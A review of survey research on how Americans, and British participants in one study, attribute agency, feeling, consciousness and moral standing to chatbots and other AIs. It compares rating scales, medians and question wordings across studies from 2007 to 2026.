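The main AIMS questions are about "robots/AIs", which include much more than chatbots. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a supplementary survey from May to July 2023, in which 1,099 Americans rated large language models in particular. Language models got lower ratings than AIs in general did in the main survey.

Answers about sentience differed in the same way. In 2023 about 20% of people said that some existing AI was sentient, but only 10% said that ChatGPT was. A question about a broad category such as AI lets people answer for the most impressive example they can think of. At least half of those who said yes to the broader question must have been thinking of something other than ChatGPT, such as a humanoid robot or a system a company was keeping secret.

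The researchers had people rate language models on 14 capacities. A factor analysis fitted the answers poorly with one dimension, better with two and well with three:

- **Thinking and getting on with people:** being rational, thinking analytically, being friendly, and understanding and upholding human values
- **Self-direction:** seeking power, having its own motives and deciding its own goals
- **Feeling:** having feelings and experiencing emotions

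Weisman's and Malle's teams had also found three dimensions, though different ones, when people judged one robot on many capacities. The researchers in 2023 were interested in the dangers of AI, so their list included seeking power, which the Harvard survey had not covered. The list had only two items about feeling and none about the body or the senses. The result still suggests that "agency" is too broad for what people see in a chatbot, since someone can think that a chatbot reasons well and deny that it wants anything.

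Self-awareness did not belong clearly to any of the three factors, with loadings of .39 on thinking, .38 on self-direction and .25 on feeling. Consciousness had been similarly hard to place in the Harvard survey.

A single score for perceived mind hides these distinctions. The 2024 AIMS average of 45.6 combines two ratings for feeling with two for thinking, so it does not show that anyone thought AIs were halfway to having a mind. A person who gave 0 for both feeling ratings and 90 for both thinking ratings would have scored 45.

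### ChatGPT, a rock and a robot puppy

The survey in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* is the closest researchers have come to repeating the Harvard survey with chatbots. It covered 14 AIs and 12 other entities. The 975 participants, all Americans recruited through Prolific, each saw 13 of the 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

Respondents rated experience, agency, moral patiency and moral agency by answering two questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100. For experience, they rated the entity's capacity for pain and its capacity for pleasure. For agency, they rated its capacity to plan and its capacity to exercise self-control. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much blame it would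 deserve.

| | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest entity | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | 95.4 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla self-driving car, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | 94.3 |

Jennie is a robot puppy, and Cicero is a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. On average, people rated every AI higher for agency than for experience, as they did robots in the early surveys.

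ChatGPT's rating for experience did not differ significantly from a rock's or a computer hard drive's. Nearly 500 people rated each entity, so the study could have detected even a fairly small difference. Jennie, a toy puppy that cannot speak, scored higher than ChatGPT. Jennie has a face and fur and was described as giving comfort and responding to touch, while ChatGPT was described as answering questions. The survey does not show whether Jennie's body or its described function led to the higher rating.

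People saw more experience in Replika, a companion chatbot with a virtual human body, than in ChatGPT. But they did not see significantly more in Wysa, a mental-health chatbot that appears as a penguin, although its description mentioned empathic conversation. Describing a chatbot as empathic was therefore not enough by itself to raise its rating noticeably.

People attributed more moral patiency to ChatGPT than to a rock, though they thought it was no more able to feel. They attributed even more to the Tesla car and to Spot, a four-legged industrial robot. Harming a car can kill its passengers, and all three are useful or expensive, so these answers may reflect concern for people and property. Still, across the 14 AIs, perceived experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as perceived agency did. No AI was rated as high in moral patiency as an ant, the lowest-rated animal.

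#### Did machines lose agency between 2007 and 2025?

The three surveys that compared machines with living things seem to show people's opinion of machines getting worse as the machines got better:

| | Published 2007 | Published 2022 | Published 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Kismet | Eight, including Siri and Roomba | 14, including ChatGPT |
| Method | Comparing pairs | Rating each entity | Rating each entity |
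| Agency | Between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old | Above a fetus, below a frog | Above a hard drive, below an ant |
| Experience | About the same as a dead person | Below a fetus | Between a plate and an ant |

The surveys differ too much for the agency row to show a trend. Kismet had a flattering description and was the only machine in its survey, while ChatGPT appeared alongside programs that beat people at strategy games. By 2025 the agency measure also covered only planning and self-control, which leaves out what chatbots most obviously do well.

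The choice of animals also matters. Respondents in the latest survey read that ants work together to build nests and defend their colony, which sounds a lot like planning. Cicero scored clearly below the ant on agency but about level with a chicken and a toddler. People would therefore seem to see very little agency in Cicero or quite a lot, depending on whether a reader knew only the comparison with ants or only the one with toddlers.

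The low ratings for experience are harder to explain away, because they appeared with two different methods, for both robots and chatbots, and among both people who had used a capable language model and people who had not.

### Do two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious?

In mid-2023 the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences. The University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds of people thought such tools had "some degree of consciousness", and quoted Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* attributed the belief to users, although the sample was not limited to them. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites the result as evidence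 that chatbots tend to elicit "high attributions of consciousness".

The two-thirds are everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly has them). The other 33% chose 1. Someone who chose 3 because she did not like to rule anything out would therefore count the same as someone who chose 97.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in July and August 2024. Of these, 43% chose 1, while the majority, 57%, saw some possibility of consciousness. But the median answer was 6 and the mean was 21.5. Among the 57%, the mean works out at about 37, still well below the middle of the scale.

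Other researchers used different questions at about the same time:

| When | Who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 300 US adults | How far does ChatGPT have conscious experiences? (1 to 100) | 67% above 1 |
| July–August 2024 | 410 US adults | The same | 57% above 1; median 6, mean 21.5 |
| May 2024 | 825 US adults | How probable is it that an AI with subjective experience exists now? | Median 5%, mean 16% |
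| May–July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Is ChatGPT sentient? | 10% yes |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 US adults | Is any existing AI sentient? | 17% yes |

The May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues found a median of 5%, very close to the median of 6 that Colombatto and colleagues found two months later. The means are also similar. In both surveys, about half the public gave a number near zero and a minority gave much higher ones, which pulled up the mean. Much of the apparent disagreement between these medians and the figure of two-thirds of people believing in conscious chatbots disappears once the results are in the same form.

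The two numbers measure slightly different things. Dreksler's respondents gave a probability, whereas a person who gives ChatGPT 20 out of 100 may mean that it probably isn't conscious or that it is slightly conscious. Dreksler and colleagues also asked about any AI in the world, which should have made their figure higher than one for ChatGPT alone. Their definition of subjective experience included perceiving as well as feeling, and people had long been more willing to say that machines can see than that they can feel pain.

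Sampling does not explain the high figure. The 2024 respondents came from Prolific, whose users were less likely than members of the national panels to say that a sentient AI exists. Even more people might have scored above 1 in a national sample.

#### Thinking, feeling and the word "conscious"

Colombatto and colleagues also had people rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, on the same scale from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as memory, reasoning and planning, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. This is the largest gap between thinking and feeling in any of the later surveys. ChatGPT's gap was much smaller in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, where no AI scored above 40 on agency. The difference is probably because Colombatto's list included knowing and communicating.

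The AIMS rating for feelings, 36.5, is about three times as high as the 12 for ChatGPT. AIMS respondents rated all existing AIs, while Colombatto's rated only ChatGPT, and the samples came from different places. Colombatto's team also removed 82 people who failed attention checks. People who answer at random average about 50 on such a scale, so if one person in ten did so, an average of 12 would rise to about 16. Careless answers may therefore explain a few points of the gap, but surely not most of it.

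People who saw more feeling in ChatGPT also rated it as more conscious. Ratings of its intelligence were much more weakly related to ratings of its consciousness. So Americans who disagree about whether ChatGPT is conscious seem to disagree mainly about whether it feels. The Harvard survey had found consciousness tied equally to both dimensions, but that analysis compared 13 characters, while this one compared different people's opinions of ChatGPT.

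Yet the average for consciousness, 21.5, was higher than the average for the ten feelings. Some people must have thought ChatGPT might be conscious without being happy or afraid. They may have had some other kind of experience in mind, or taken "conscious" to mean alert.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds that a person may say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. The paper criticises recent surveys, including Dreksler's, for treating respondents' answers as their real beliefs. It also distinguishes between saying "ChatGPT is conscious" and implying it by saying that ChatGPT cares. Denials may not reflect real beliefs either, since a user who has grown attached to a chatbot may be embarrassed to tell a researcher that it has feelings.

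#### Does using a chatbot make people believe in it?

In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Colombatto concluded that "a conversation alone" can lead us to think that something very different from us has a mind.

The national surveys show no rise in belief as chatbots spread, which suggests that ordinary use does not have a strong effect of this kind. The share of people giving ChatGPT the lowest rating for consciousness rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024, more than chance would explain. The 2024 participants also did a quiz in which they received advice supposedly from ChatGPT, but this does not seem to have made them more sceptical, because those who took the quiz before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher ratings. Stricter removal of careless respondents could partly explain the increase in lowest ratings.

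Perhaps people who already find chatbots lifelike use them more, or use has a small effect that growing familiarity with chatbots' mistakes cancels out.

Chatbots may also have changed which tasks people think require a mind. A majority of Dreksler's public sample thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Someone who sees a chatbot comfort a friend or write a novel could conclude either that it has experiences or that such work doesn't require them. The flat trend suggests that most people have not concluded that chatbots have experiences.

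### Evidence from outside the United States

All the national surveys above are American. The most relevant work from elsewhere is *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, which reports four British experiments with 719 participants. The participants judged humans and machines in short stories that varied in how sensitively each responded to its surroundings.

The more sensitively a machine responded, the more awareness people attributed to it, just as they did with humans. But when people rated awareness and consciousness together, the machine's awareness ratings levelled off. People seem to have used "aware" loosely until the question about consciousness reminded them of a stronger meaning, which they reserved for humans. This resembles the older finding that people said the robot Jimmy saw red but denied that it felt pain.

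The experiments cannot show what share of British people think a chatbot is conscious, and the stories were about sensitivity to physical surroundings, which is not what most people use chatbots for. But the results suggest that more people will say a chatbot is aware if a survey asks only one question about its awareness than if the survey also mentions consciousness.

### Protection and rights after ChatGPT

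Dreksler and colleagues also asked what people would owe to an AI with subjective experience. The public supported protections for such AIs much less than for animals or the environment, and about as much as for businesses. Martínez and Winter had found nearly the same ranking before ChatGPT.

People again supported protecting AI more than giving it civil and political rights. More agreed than disagreed that an AI with subjective experience should have respect, legal protection and the kind of care people give pets. Freedom of expression, citizenship and the vote were among the least popular items. A strong majority thought such an AI should be accountable for its actions, so people were more willing to give it duties than rights. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* found a similar pattern, with the highest ratings for any AI at 55 for moral agency and 36 for moral patiency.

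About 80% of De Graaf's respondents in 2020 and 2021 agreed that robots should have rights to updates and energy, which were the most popular rights on the list. In Dreksler's 2024 survey, only 49% of the public supported a similar group of "computing rights", which were among the least popular. People may have come to see a well-supplied AI as a danger, but the questions also differed. De Graaf's respondents could think of an appliance, whereas Dreksler's were thinking of a being with experiences. The computing rights also included self-development, which suggests a machine that makes itself more powerful.

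Support for bans also varied between surveys. In May 2024, only 31% of Dreksler's public sample agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. In the AIMS wave later that year, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The AIMS percentage leaves out people with no opinion, but that explains only part of the difference, because counting only the people who took a side in Dreksler's survey would raise support there to just 43%. Wording may also have mattered. In Dreksler's survey, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, so some people who opposed building them did not want the government to forbid it.

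In a new question, Dreksler and colleagues asked people how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67%, but the median probability people gave that any such AI existed was 5%. This gap helps explain why chatbots get so little moral concern, because a typical respondent could accept that machines with feelings matter and still see no reason to worry about ChatGPT.

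Expectations about the future were much higher and had changed little. The Sentience Institute reported that respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey gave an average chance of 60% that AIs would be sentient within 100 years. Dreksler's respondents gave an average chance of 58% that AI would have subjective experience by 2100, and 37% that no AI ever would. The AI researchers in the same study gave a lower chance of "never", 29%, but thought it even less likely than the public did that such an AI already existed, with a median of 1%.

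### Early questions without a later counterpart

The later surveys repeated only some of the early questions. They show how much feeling people attribute to ChatGPT, but they did not test whether a story about someone tormenting a chatbot makes people more willing to say that it suffers, as the story about George the robot did. They also did not measure how long a person hesitates before erasing a chatbot that begs to keep its memory.

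Some of the early methods would have to be redesigned for chatbots, which have no sensors to stab and can't be put in a closet. Researchers could instead have a user insult a chatbot for an hour, or delete a companion that somebody has talked to for a year. If they deleted a companion, they would have to separate concern for the chatbot from concern for the person who loses it. The same problem arose when people condemned the destruction of someone else's robot.

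The later surveys also left out children. Among the children who met Robovie, the younger ones were more likely than the 15-year-olds to say that it had feelings. Children can now talk to a chatbot every day, but surveys of adults give little idea of whether those who do would say it has feelings.
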